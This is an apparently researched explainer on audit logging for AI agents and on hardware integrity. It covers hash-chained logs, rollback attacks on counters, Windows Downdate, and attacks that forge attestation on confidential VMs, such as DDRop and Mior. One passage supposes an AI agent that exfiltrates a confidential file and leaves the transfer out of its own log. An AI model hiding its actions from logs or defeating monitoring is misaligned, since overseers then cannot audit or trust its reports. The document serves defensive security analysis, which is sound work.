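Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a simpler tool, a free Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an AI agent. The package writes one line for each action, such as a call to a model or a person's approval, and each line contains a hash of the line before it. A customer can check the file without a key or an account.

As with any hash chain, an operator can delete a day's entries and recompute the rest. Kuan's remedy is an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If both values match the log, a customer knows that the records the witness counted are still there and unchanged. The customer must still trust that the witness is independent of the operator and that the agent's software made accurate records. Help Net Security gives no measurements of the tool's speed or its success at detecting tampering. Kuan plans to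 fund the work by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need one.

### False entries and missing entries

All these systems protect an entry only after the logging program has produced it. If the program writes "allowed" when the server denied the request, they protect the false entry too.

An event that nobody recorded is even harder to find. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the program gives the next number to the next event it records. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for completeness, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the log. Beshane likewise excludes requests that avoid his policy check.

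Designers leave some events out of a log deliberately. Zhao and colleagues record 68 kinds of request to the kernel and ignore the rest. Their Nitro-R version also drops repeated events before signing them, which removed about 88% of entries in the stress tests and 50% with ordinary applications. This saves space, but an auditor can no longer count how often a program read a file within a short time.

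To discover a missing entry, an auditor needs a record made by someone else. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to an outside storage service and its own log omits the transfer. Several other records might reveal it:

- The storage service may have logged the upload and charged for it.
- The organization's network equipment may have recorded the time, the destination and the amount of data, even if encryption hid the contents.
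- The server that held the file may have logged the read request.
- Another agent that delegated the task may have kept its own request and the reply.

The simplest comparison is between counts. If the agent's log lists 412 calls to the storage service and the service's bill lists 413, the auditor knows one of the records is wrong and can look for the extra call. Similarly, if a customer holds a receipt from RuntimeGuard-AI and the operator can't produce the matching record, the operator has lost or removed it.

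These records are useful only if no one person can alter all of them. An administrator who manages the agent, the file server and the network equipment could remove the event from each. An action that stays inside one machine, such as an agent changing its own temporary files, may leave no outside record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by sending every tool call through a gateway in protected hardware. The gateway would use attestation to prove that it was running the published recording program, so an auditor would not have to trust the operator to leave the recorder on. The agent must still have no other route to its tools, and they have not yet built this version.

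Kuan told Help Net Security that the evidence can be incomplete after a real attack, and gave the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He said Hugging Face described roughly 17,600 actions over five days and acknowledged that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help them monitor it in use. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must also record, among other details, when each use began and ended.

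The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The 2027 date covers uses such as hiring, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no blockchain or other cryptographic protection for them. A text file that an administrator can edit could satisfy the article's wording, although the Act's cybersecurity rules might require more. Kuan says that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, does require tamper-evident logs and that insurers have begun to ask about them.

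## Can hardware tell an old valid copy from the current one?

A rollback replaces the current copy of a record with an older, validly signed or encrypted one. If an operator restores last week's log, an outside witness can expose the change, but it is harder for a machine to detect on its own. The old log's contents, hashes and signatures are all genuine, so checking them reveals nothing wrong.

### Why the old signature still verifies

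A signature check gives the same result every time for the same data, signature and public key, so an old copy with a valid signature still passes after a newer one replaces it. Adding a date to the data helps only if the machine also has the latest copy's date to compare it with.

Suppose a company signs checkpoint 6, a saved copy of its model's weights, in June. In July, its staff find that a certain phrasing makes the model reveal customers' personal data, so they retrain it and sign checkpoint 7. In August, an intruder with administrator rights copies checkpoint 6 back onto the server. The loading program hashes the file, confirms that the company signed that hash, and starts the flawed model. The intruder didn't need the signing key or any knowledge of how to alter weights.

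Encrypting the file doesn't help, because the old copy decrypts as well as the new one. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting cloud applications' stored data, criticizes two existing tools that encrypt files and check their integrity. Both tools store the information they check against in the same file system as the data, so an attacker can roll back the data and that information together.

Protected processors have the same weakness. Intel's SGX runs selected programs in enclaves, regions of memory that the operating system can't read or alter. But an enclave loses its memory when it stops, and has to get its saved data from the operating system when it restarts. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a payment program with a balance of 300. It pays out 100 and then 200, which leaves nothing. If an attacker then restarts it with the saved balance of 300, it can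 pay out the same money again.

### A counter that only goes up

A monotonic counter is a number in protected storage that software can raise but can't lower. Each time a program saves its state, it includes the counter's new value and computes a MAC or signature over both, so nobody can give an old copy a new number. When the program restarts, it accepts the state only if

number in the saved state = current value of the counter

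For software and model releases, designers can use a looser rule that accepts any version at or above the counter. The server in the example would raise its counter to 7 when it installed checkpoint 7, and would then reject checkpoint 6.

The counter holds the newest version this server has installed, which may not be the newest that exists. If the server was switched off in July, its counter still holds 6, so the server accepts the flawed checkpoint. To detect this, someone has to compare the server's version with the company's current one.

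### When the power fails between two steps

The program has to save its state to disk and raise a counter stored elsewhere, and the power can fail between the two steps. Suppose the counter is at 7 and the program is about to save state 8.

| Order | What exists after the failure | Result at the next start |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the counter, then save | Counter at 8, newest state numbered 7 | The program rejects its only honest state |
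| Save, then raise the counter | Counter at 7, states 7 and 8 both on the disk | The program can't tell which state to continue from |

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes the first outcome as permanent. The counter can't go down and no state numbered 8 exists, so the program will never run again. An administrator could set up a new counter and tell the program to trust state 7, but an attacker would want the same power in order to make the program accept an old state.

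With the second order, the strict rule accepts state 7 and discards the newer state. If the program also accepts a state one ahead of the counter, whoever controls the disk can choose between the two states. For example, if a program locks a file after three wrong passwords, an attacker can make a guess, cut the power before the counter rises, and restore the state from before the guess. The program can withhold its answer until the counter rises, but that may not be enough. Parno and colleagues rejected a similar scheme because an attacker might infer the answer from the program's running time or the size of the new state.

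*Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, says that after a crash, a protected program should either recover from its last stored state or stop because it has detected tampering. A plain counter can't reliably tell these cases apart.

### Where counters are kept, and how fast they wear out

The TPM registers used in measured boot reset when the machine restarts, so they can't serve as lasting counters. But a TPM also has some built-in counters and a small amount of nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Access rules can tie that memory to particular register values, so that only an approved program can change it.

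Parno and colleagues tested three chips that followed version 1.2 of the TPM standard, and Matetic and colleagues tested Intel's counter service for SGX.

| Storage | Time per increase or write | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPM 1.2 counter | 30 to 68 milliseconds | One increase every 3.6 or 4.1 seconds on two of the three chips |
| TPM 1.2 nonvolatile memory | 34 to 82 milliseconds | About 100,000 writes in the chip's expected lifetime |
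| Intel SGX counter | 80 to 250 milliseconds | Unusable after about 1.05 million writes |

At one write per second, the TPM memory would reach its limit in less than 28 hours. The SGX counter would last about three days at four increases per second, or two years at one per minute. The TPM figures come from old chips, so they may not apply to current ones.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports a shorter time for the SGX counter, 60 milliseconds on Windows. When the researchers simulated that delay on Linux, their test service completed only 12 operations per second.

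Intel's counters were also easy to delete. Intel stored them in the motherboard flash chip that held the startup firmware. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard battery erased them all. A program that depended on a deleted counter would have to stop or trust whatever state it received.

Many phones and small computers use a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a reserved area of the flash storage. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, and the chip counts the writes to this area. Each write command must include the current count and a MAC over the count and the data. If both are correct, the chip stores the data and raises the count, so it rejects the old command if an attacker resends it. To read the data, the processor sends a nonce, which the chip must include in its authenticated reply, as in a TPM report.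 The count has 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion writes, although the flash cells may wear out sooner.

A single protected value can cover many files. The 2020 paper *Trust Management as a Service* describes PALÆMON, a service that stores a short tag representing the current contents of an application's files. The application sends a new tag whenever it synchronizes its files, closes one or exits. PALÆMON protects its own state with an SGX counter, so an attacker must roll back that counter before rolling back the files. According to the paper, applications can keep counters in these protected files and increment them about 100,000 times as fast as the SGX counter.

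### Memoir: storing the history instead of a number

Memoir solves the crash problem by replacing the counter with a hash of every request that the program has received:

summary<sub>n</sub> = H(summary<sub>n−1</sub> || request<sub>n</sub>)

The TPM holds the latest summary, and each saved state includes the summary that was current when the program saved it. For every request, Memoir follows the same order:

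1. Software outside the protected program saves the request to disk, where the previous state already is.
2. Memoir updates the summary in the TPM.
3. The protected program carries out the request.
4. The outside software saves the new state.

In the toy hash function from the TPM example, if the summary is 16 and the next request is number 25, the TPM's new value is 3 × 16 + 25 = 73. Suppose the power then fails before step 4. After the restart, the disk holds the state marked 16 and request 25. Memoir combines them and gets 73, which matches the TPM's value, so it can safely run the request again to produce the lost state.

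An attacker who restores the same state and tries request 30 instead gets 78, which doesn't match. The attacker learns nothing new by repeating request 25, because Memoir requires programs to be deterministic, so the same state and request always give the same result. Any random numbers must come from a secret starting value inside the saved state.

Parno and colleagues measured the delays on a desktop computer of the time. Starting the protected program took about 50 milliseconds, and encryption and integrity checks added 7. Rollback protection added another 76 milliseconds: 43 to save the request to disk and 33 to write to the TPM.

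The basic version writes to the TPM's nonvolatile memory on every request, so a busy program would soon wear it out. An optimized version keeps the running summary in a TPM register and copies it to nonvolatile memory only at shutdown. This saves 17 milliseconds per request and reduces the writes to two per startup. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last more than 136 years, which implies about one restart per day.

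The optimized version needs a backup power supply, because a sudden power cut would clear the register before Memoir could copy it. If the copy is missing, a marker in nonvolatile memory reveals this and Memoir won't continue. The researchers wrote the copying routine but didn't install it to run automatically at shutdown. Their machine-checked proofs show that neither version lets an attacker roll back the state, assuming that the protected code is correct and that the attacker can't physically read the machine's memory.

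### ROTE and Nimble: moving the counter to a group of machines

In ROTE, Matetic and colleagues avoid slow local counters by having machines keep counters for one another. When an enclave saves its state, it sends its new counter value to enclaves on other machines, which hold it in memory. After a restart, it requests the latest value from them and compares it with the value in its saved state.

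Some machines may be switched off, and an attacker may control others. To tolerate u unreachable machines and f compromised processors, a group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines. With one of each, that makes four. An update needs confirmation from n − u machines, here three, and so does a later request for the latest value. Any two sets of three machines out of four have at least two in common. At most one of those two is compromised, so at least one honest machine has the latest value.

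A ROTE update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, compared with at least 80 for Intel's counter in the same researchers' tests. Groups of machines spread over distant sites needed hundreds of milliseconds or more. ROTE assumes that an attacker may control the software and network of every machine but can break into only a few of the processors.

An attacker can still defeat ROTE by resetting the entire group to its initial state. This is difficult if several organizations run the machines, but much easier if one operator owns them all. *Trust Management as a Service* also notes that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than that of a counter in the platform's own hardware.

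Nimble, a system published in 2023, uses a group of protected machines to detect rollbacks in existing cloud storage. An application records each new state in a log, and the protected machines hold the log's latest hash, so the application can check whether the storage service has returned an old state. The cloud provider doesn't have to change its service.

The slowdown depends on how often the application records a new state. *Rollbaccine* (2025), which presents a competing system, explains that Nimble can record updates in batches, but an attacker can then roll back the most recent updates without detection. With batching off, each log entry has to wait for the one before it. In a test its developers ran on file operations such as creating, deleting and renaming, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble without batching. Rollbaccine works below the file system, so ordinary programs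 need no changes, but a cloud storage service gets the protection only if its provider installs it.

The collective-memory system from 2017 has a similar tradeoff. With batching, it was 96 to 2,063 times as fast as the simulated SGX counter, but unlike the counter, it does not detect a rollback immediately.

### Windows Downdate

In August 2024, the security researcher Alon Leviev demonstrated Windows Downdate, a technique that takes over the Windows Update process and uses it to install old versions of important system components. The old versions brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, yet Windows still appeared fully up to date. SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks* reported on his talk at the Black Hat security conference.

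The old Microsoft files were genuine, like the June checkpoint in the earlier example. The computer also relied on its own record of installed updates, which showed it as up to date even after the attack had changed the files. According to Help Net Security's *“Perfect” Windows downgrade attack turns fixed vulnerabilities into zero-days*, Leviev got the idea from BlackLotus, malware that had used a known flaw to get past secure boot.

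The attack requires administrator rights. SC Magazine's *Windows Downdate attack totally undermines Windows security fix not yet ready* treats this as a low barrier, because Windows makes a computer's first user an administrator by default. But even administrators are not supposed to get past virtualization-based security (VBS), which uses a hypervisor to protect certain secrets and security checks from the rest of Windows. An attacker could get around some of these protections by restoring old VBS files.

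Microsoft had no complete fix when Leviev gave his talk. According to *CVE-2024-21302* (2024), the VBS flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Microsoft released an optional protection on 13 August 2024 and declared its mitigations complete on 8 July 2025. Two days later, Microsoft added that the mitigations covered the remaining older versions of Windows 10 and Windows Server. The entry doesn't cover a second attack that Leviev showed, which used the folder where Windows keeps files from a previous installation.

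The optional protection is a signed policy that blocks outdated VBS files. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) explains that Windows also stores a setting in the computer's firmware, outside the disk. If someone deletes the policy or replaces it with an older one, Windows will not start. Restoring old files can't change the firmware setting, so it gives the computer a fixed reference, much as a counter would.

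It can also lock out an honest owner. After an administrator applies the policy, removing a Windows update can stop the computer from starting, with no error message. Reformatting the disk doesn't help, and the owner has to turn off secure boot to remove the lock. Microsoft therefore left this protection optional and added a weaker policy that is on by default. This policy blocks old VBS files while it is loaded but has no lock in the firmware, so the computer can still start after someone removes an update.

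Newer systems, including Windows 11 version 24H2, can decrypt data protected by VBS only when the matching version of the default policy is in force, so an attacker who restores both the old files and the old policy can't read that data. Owners can still go back one update without losing access if they haven't applied the optional policy.

A remote verifier can detect an old policy too. Measured boot records the policy version, and Microsoft's attestation service does not report a computer as healthy if the version is below a set minimum. The minimum comes from the service, so changing the computer's own list of updates doesn't affect it.

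### Rollbacks that the owner wants

Microsoft's one-update allowance reflects a common need to return to an earlier version. If a new checkpoint gives bad answers, a company may want to restore the previous one within minutes, but a strict counter would block it. The company could re-sign the old weights under a higher number, but it would have to decide who may do that and keep a record of it.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present Rebound, a system that permits a rollback if a written policy authorizes it. Rebound restores the program, its settings and its data as a single operation, so a crash can't leave a mixture of old and new. It also records the change in a tamper-evident log for auditors. The researchers tried it with GitLab, a service for building and releasing software, and report low overhead.

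### What a matching counter proves

If nobody has reset the counter, a match proves that the state is the last one saved by software authorized to raise the counter, but the contents can still be false. For example, an insider who persuades the company to sign harmful weights as checkpoint 8 can install them on every server, and the servers will then reject checkpoint 7.

A false log entry gets the same protection. Suppose an administrator uses the approved logging program to change "denied" to "allowed". The program saves the edited log as state 8 and raises the counter to 8. If a colleague later restores a backup that still contains "denied", the program rejects it as an old copy.

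## Does encrypted memory detect changes made from outside?

A counter can reveal that someone has restored an old file. But while a program uses a record, the current copy is in memory, and on a rented server the cloud provider's software can normally read and change that memory. Intel and AMD designed confidential virtual machines to prevent this. The processor encrypts their memory and isolates it from the host's software, including the hypervisor. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects one program at a time, in an enclave.

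### Whom a confidential virtual machine distrusts

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's design treats the hypervisor as hostile, although the hypervisor still decides which physical memory the customer's virtual machine uses and can pause the machine and control its disks and network connection. The host's operating system, the provider's management tools, other customers, and employees with administrator rights on the host are also untrusted.

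The customer still has to trust AMD, the software inside the virtual machine, and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that creates the encryption keys and signs attestation reports. The customer also has to trust whoever houses the server not to physically tamper with it while it runs. This is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, even though the design doesn't require the customer to trust that company's software.

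### What encryption alone lets through

The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor chip and decrypts it on the way back. Under SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor never receives. The encrypted value also depends on the address, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value, while writing it to another address produces a different one.

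As a simplified example, suppose the controller encrypts a number by adding a key of 37 and the memory address, then keeping the last two digits. A virtual machine stores a user's permission at address 10, using 52 for "allowed" and 25 for "denied". It first stores "allowed", which is encrypted as 52 + 37 + 10 = 99. It later changes the permission to "denied", which is encrypted as 25 + 37 + 10 = 72. Address 20 holds another user's "allowed", which is encrypted as 09, the last two digits of 52 + 37 + 20 = 109.

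The table shows what the virtual machine gets when it next looks up the first user's permission.

| What the host does | Decryption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 − 37 − 10 = 25 | "Denied" |
| Overwrites 72 with 80 | 80 − 37 − 10 = 33 | Meaningless |
| Copies 09 from address 20 to address 10 | 9 − 37 − 10 = −38, add 100 to get 62 | Meaningless |
| Redirects the read to address 20 | 9 − 37 − 20 = −48, add 100 to get 52 | "Allowed" |
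| Restores the old value, 99 | 99 − 37 − 10 = 52 | "Allowed" |

None of these changes causes a decryption error, because any bytes decrypt to some value. A meaningless value might crash the program, or it might by chance change a setting in the attacker's favour. The last two changes return a valid but wrong value, and the host can make both without the key. The host redirects the read by editing the page table that maps the virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, and it restores the old value by copying back bytes it saved earlier.

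### The counter tree in the first SGX

Intel's first version of SGX, released in 2015, could detect all four changes. The processor kept a counter for every 64-byte block of protected memory and raised it at each write. It then computed

MAC = H<sub>K</sub>(data, address, counter)

and stored the MAC and the counter in ordinary memory. Each group of counters had a MAC of its own, which included a counter from the level above, and the top counters stayed on the chip. As in a Merkle tree, restoring old data therefore caused a mismatch at some level, because nobody outside could change the values on the chip.

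The tree covered only 128 megabytes, and about 96 of those were left for protected programs. Counters and MACs were 56 bits long, so eight of either fit in a 64-byte block. The counters therefore took up an eighth as much memory as the data, the MACs took another eighth, and the upper levels added a little more:

1/8 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … ≈ 27%

For one terabyte of data, the same layout would need about 270 gigabytes. It would also slow the server. Each read requires several of these values, and the processor would often have to fetch them from memory because its cache can hold only a tiny part of such a large tree.

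Intel dropped the tree from Scalable SGX, its later version for servers, and neither TDX nor SEV-SNP has one. According to researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Intel and AMD gave up freshness checks to protect more memory.

### AMD's ownership table

SEV-SNP instead relies on the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry shows which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table for one terabyte of memory takes only 4 gigabytes.

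In the toy example, the host could no longer put 80, 09 or 99 at address 10, because the page belongs to the virtual machine and the processor would block the write. If the host redirected the read to address 20, the processor would find a different guest address in that page's entry and report a fault. Asad and colleagues conclude that the hypervisor can't change the virtual machine's data without detection.

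However, the processor checks only who is using a page and where the page belongs, and doesn't compare the page's contents with an earlier state. If someone reaches the same memory cells by another route, or flips bits in them with Rowhammer, the table stays correct and the processor reports no fault.

### The two integrity modes of Intel TDX

TDX's default mode, logical integrity, stores one extra bit with each 64-byte block to mark it as part of a confidential virtual machine. When outside software writes to the block, the processor clears the bit, and the virtual machine's next read causes an error.

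The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC to each block. Random data would pass this check about once in 268 million tries. But the MAC includes no counter, so an old block with its old MAC still passes.

The next table assumes that an attacker can change the contents of the memory chips without going through the processor's access checks.

| Design | What the processor checks | Altered data | Older data from the same address |
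|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX | MACs and counters, up to the chip | Caught | Caught |
| SEV-SNP | Owner and address of the page | Missed | Missed |
| TDX, logical integrity | Ownership bit | Missed | Missed |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Ownership bit and MAC | Caught | Missed |

### BadRAM and the check at startup

The 2024 BadRAM attack got around the ownership table with about $10 of equipment. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size when the computer starts. BadRAM changes this information so that the module reports twice its real capacity (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). This creates aliases, pairs of addresses that lead to the same memory cells.

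Suppose a memory module has 8 rows but reports 16. In binary, row 3 is 0011 and row 11 is 1011. The module ignores the first digit, so both addresses reach row 3. The ownership table assigns row 3 to a customer and row 11 to the host. When the host writes to row 11, the processor confirms that the host owns that row and permits the write, which changes the customer's data in row 3.

Wilke, who helped develop BadRAM, says the aliases give the host's software back the write access that SEV-SNP removed. The host can't create meaningful encrypted data without the key, but it can save encrypted data and restore it later. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports. The Secure Processor keeps a measurement of each virtual machine's starting software in protected memory, and an attacker who replaces that measurement can make an altered machine look like an approved one.

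Intel's processors already searched for aliases at startup, which protected TDX and Scalable SGX from this attack. AMD responded with a similar check. Asad and colleagues add that the attestation report now shows whether the server completed the check, so a customer can refuse to send data to a server that skipped it.

### Battering RAM, after the check

Like measured boot, a startup check can't detect later changes. Battering RAM, an attack published in 2025, exploits this limit with an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and a memory module. According to the electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025), an interposer costs under $50 to build.

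During startup, the interposer passes every signal through unchanged, so the processor finds no aliases. The Hacker News quotes its developers as saying that the interposer passes all trust checks at this stage. The attacker then activates the circuit, which changes some address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells.

On Intel servers, the researchers could read and write memory protected by Scalable SGX in plaintext. Scalable SGX uses one key for all enclaves on a processor, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt data saved from a victim's enclave at the same address. On AMD servers, the attack produced false attestation reports for SEV-SNP, as BadRAM had. The interposer works only with DDR4 memory, so the attack did not extend to TDX, which runs on servers with DDR5.

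Another attack from October 2025, TEE.fail, used an interposer on DDR5 memory, but only to observe the traffic. Its developers extracted secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP servers, according to The Hacker News (2025). In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could sign false reports without changing anything in memory.

### DDRop: writes that disappear

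*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, and it takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

The design of DDR5 makes aliases impractical, so DDRop drops writes instead. The interposer corrupts a write command. The memory module detects the error, discards the command and sends an alert, which the interposer blocks, so the processor treats the write as complete. When the processor next reads the address, it gets the old data, which decrypts correctly.

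Suh and colleagues had identified the same weakness in the early XOM processor. The tree in the first version of SGX should detect old data put back into memory, because the counters on the chip would no longer match it.

The researchers used the dropped writes to take over page tables on TDX. Intel's trusted firmware manages these tables so that the hypervisor can't redirect a protected machine's memory. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data the attacker left there earlier. The processor treats this data as genuine entries, which lets the attacker's virtual machine reach any physical address on the server.

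In TDX's default mode, this was enough to read a victim's memory. The researchers overwrote the setting that controls the victim's debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's data. They didn't have the victim's key, so the overwritten setting decrypted to random bits and had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

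1 − 0.5<sup>n</sup>

or about 97% after five. The researchers then restored the original encrypted data. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

A second attack works even with cryptographic integrity. The attacker starts a virtual machine with altered software and replaces its stored launch measurement with that of an approved machine. This measurement is encrypted with the attacker's virtual machine's key, so the attacker can write a chosen value through the processor, which also computes a correct MAC. Intel's firmware then signs a report containing the false measurement. A customer who relied on that report could send confidential data to the attacker's machine.

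The effects on AMD appear more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can interfere with machines protected by SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

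### Mior and misdirected writes at startup

Other attacks published in 2026 work without an interposer. AMD's server processors consist of several chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. The hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, can both change how this network routes data. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that the Secure Processor depends on the routes they set, even though SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted.

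In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, which exploits this conflict while the server starts. The Secure Processor has to fill in the ownership table, but the altered routing keeps its writes from arriving, and startup still finishes normally. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could then read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports.

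Mior, which became public in November, exploits a different flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the Secure Processor seems to read the table back after writing it, to confirm that the values arrived. The researchers redirected its reads and writes to a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the same values, so the check succeeded, but part of the real table in main memory stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

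The hypervisor could then change the table. The researchers turned on debug mode in a virtual machine that had disabled it, and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious machine, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software.

*Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although it needs control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, as well as a device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested it on one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they lacked suitable equipment to test them.

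### Old data without an interposer

Without added hardware, a hypervisor has also been able to make protected machines use old data, as DDRop does. In 2024, *CacheWarp* described how a hypervisor could discard a virtual machine's recent changes while they were still in the processor's cache, so that the machine continued with the older values in main memory. AMD fixed this by updating the processor's microcode, its internal low-level instructions.

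AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a later flaw in fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors. A malicious hypervisor can make the Secure Processor bypass the cache when it copies a page of protected memory. If the virtual machine's latest changes are still in the cache, the copy won't include them. The old data is correctly encrypted and has the correct owner, so neither the encryption nor the ownership check reveals the loss.

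### The root secret in AMD's Milan processors

Attestation reports include the server's firmware version, so a customer can reject a server with known flaws. AMD also has to prevent old firmware from claiming to be new. It does this by deriving the signing key from a root secret in the chip and the firmware's version number. In simplified form,

S<sub>v−1</sub> = H(S<sub>v</sub>)

where S<sub>255</sub> is the root secret and version v of the firmware receives S<sub>v</sub>. As with the logging keys that Bellare and Yee proposed, the calculation works in only one direction, so version 3 can compute the values for versions 2, 1 and 0 but not for version 4. Anyone with the root secret can compute them all.

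Shen and Qin extracted this secret from an EPYC 7413, one of the Milan processors that introduced SEV-SNP. They needed administrator rights on the host and had to replace the firmware in the server's flash memory, which an attacker can do remotely through the management controller.

The attack got past two protections, the first of which was a signature check on the Secure Processor's firmware. On Milan, the processor checks the signature on the encrypted firmware before decrypting it. The researchers changed the decryption key, which made the processor run different code even though the file's signature was still valid. AMD had acknowledged this flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number so that an attacker who used the flaw would get only the oldest version's key. In Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the Secure Processor prevents this step of the attack by also checking a hash of the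 decrypted firmware.

The second protection covered the root secret, which the chip stores in fuses. These are tiny links that the chip can permanently change from 0 to 1. After startup, the hardware prevents software from reading the fuses but not from changing more of them. The chip also has an error-correcting code and a checksum that could reveal an altered secret, but both were switched off. The researchers worked out the original secret by altering it and comparing the resulting keys.

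An attacker who has extracted a chip's secret could sign attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. Each chip has a different secret, so the attacker has to extract it from a chip they control. But a customer who accepts reports from any genuine Milan processor would also accept the forged ones.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. The danger remains because AMD can't change the built-in startup code that contains the flaw, and Milan processors still accept the old firmware.

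### Access and fixes

All of these attacks require control of the host's software. The table shows what else each one requires. The release dates for the Fabricked fixes come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, and those for Mior come from The Hacker News.

| Attack | Further access needed | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Brief access to the memory modules, though software is sometimes enough | AMD firmware checks for aliases at startup |
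| Battering RAM | One visit to install an interposer on DDR4 memory | The startup check doesn't detect it |
| DDRop | One visit to install an interposer on DDR5 memory | The affected designs still lack freshness checks |
| Fabricked | Control of the BIOS | Firmware released in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Control of the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026, with further firmware for server makers planned for December |
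| Milan key extraction | Ability to replace the server's firmware | None for the flaw in the startup code |

A fix protects customers only if the server's owner installs it. AMD publishes the minimum version numbers that customers should look for in SEV-SNP attestation reports. On Milan, an owner who has extracted the root secret can forge the version numbers in those reports.

### The owner of the server

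AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks on memory outside the scope of these products' protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says that for this reason the company plans no mitigation. AMD has made exceptions, such as the startup check that followed BadRAM. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places another attack that requires physical access outside the threat model, but still lists firmware updates against it as an extra layer of defence.

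De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the servers and can open them at any time. Installing DDRop takes a single visit, and the rest of the attack runs in software. A dishonest technician could make that visit, or someone could add the interposer before the server is delivered. The authorities could also force a provider to give them access.

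The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears that a remote intruder will take over the hypervisor, but much less useful to one who wants protection from the provider itself. Mior and the Milan attack can't be dismissed on these grounds, because AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS and the hypervisor as hostile.

### Writes from inside the protected machine

Even if nobody attacks the hardware, none of these mechanisms detects an administrator inside the confidential virtual machine changing "denied" to "allowed" in its log. The processor confirms that the virtual machine owns the page and encrypts the new word with the correct key. TDX's cryptographic integrity mode would add a correct MAC, and the original version of SGX would have incremented the counter and updated its tree.

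An intruder could make the same edit by exploiting a flaw in the machine's software through an ordinary network request. As with a TPM report, the edit would not change the launch measurement in the attestation report.

Encryption can make such an edit harder to discover. A monitor like Copilot, which runs on a separate card and reads the computer's memory, would get only encrypted data and couldn't check it for signs of an intruder.

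One remedy is to keep the log in a second confidential virtual machine that, like HardLog's separate device, has no command for changing old entries. The provider could still shut it down at any moment, because SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee that a virtual machine will keep running. Any entries the second machine hadn't yet saved elsewhere would be lost.

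## Can hardware show that the weights in use are the approved ones?

Finished weights are easier to check than a growing log because every byte should stay the same from when a company approves them until it replaces them. But the answers users receive come from a GPU working on a copy of the approved file, after software has read the file from a disk, rearranged the numbers and sent them to the GPU's memory. Existing checks cover the start of this process much better than the end.

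### Signed model files

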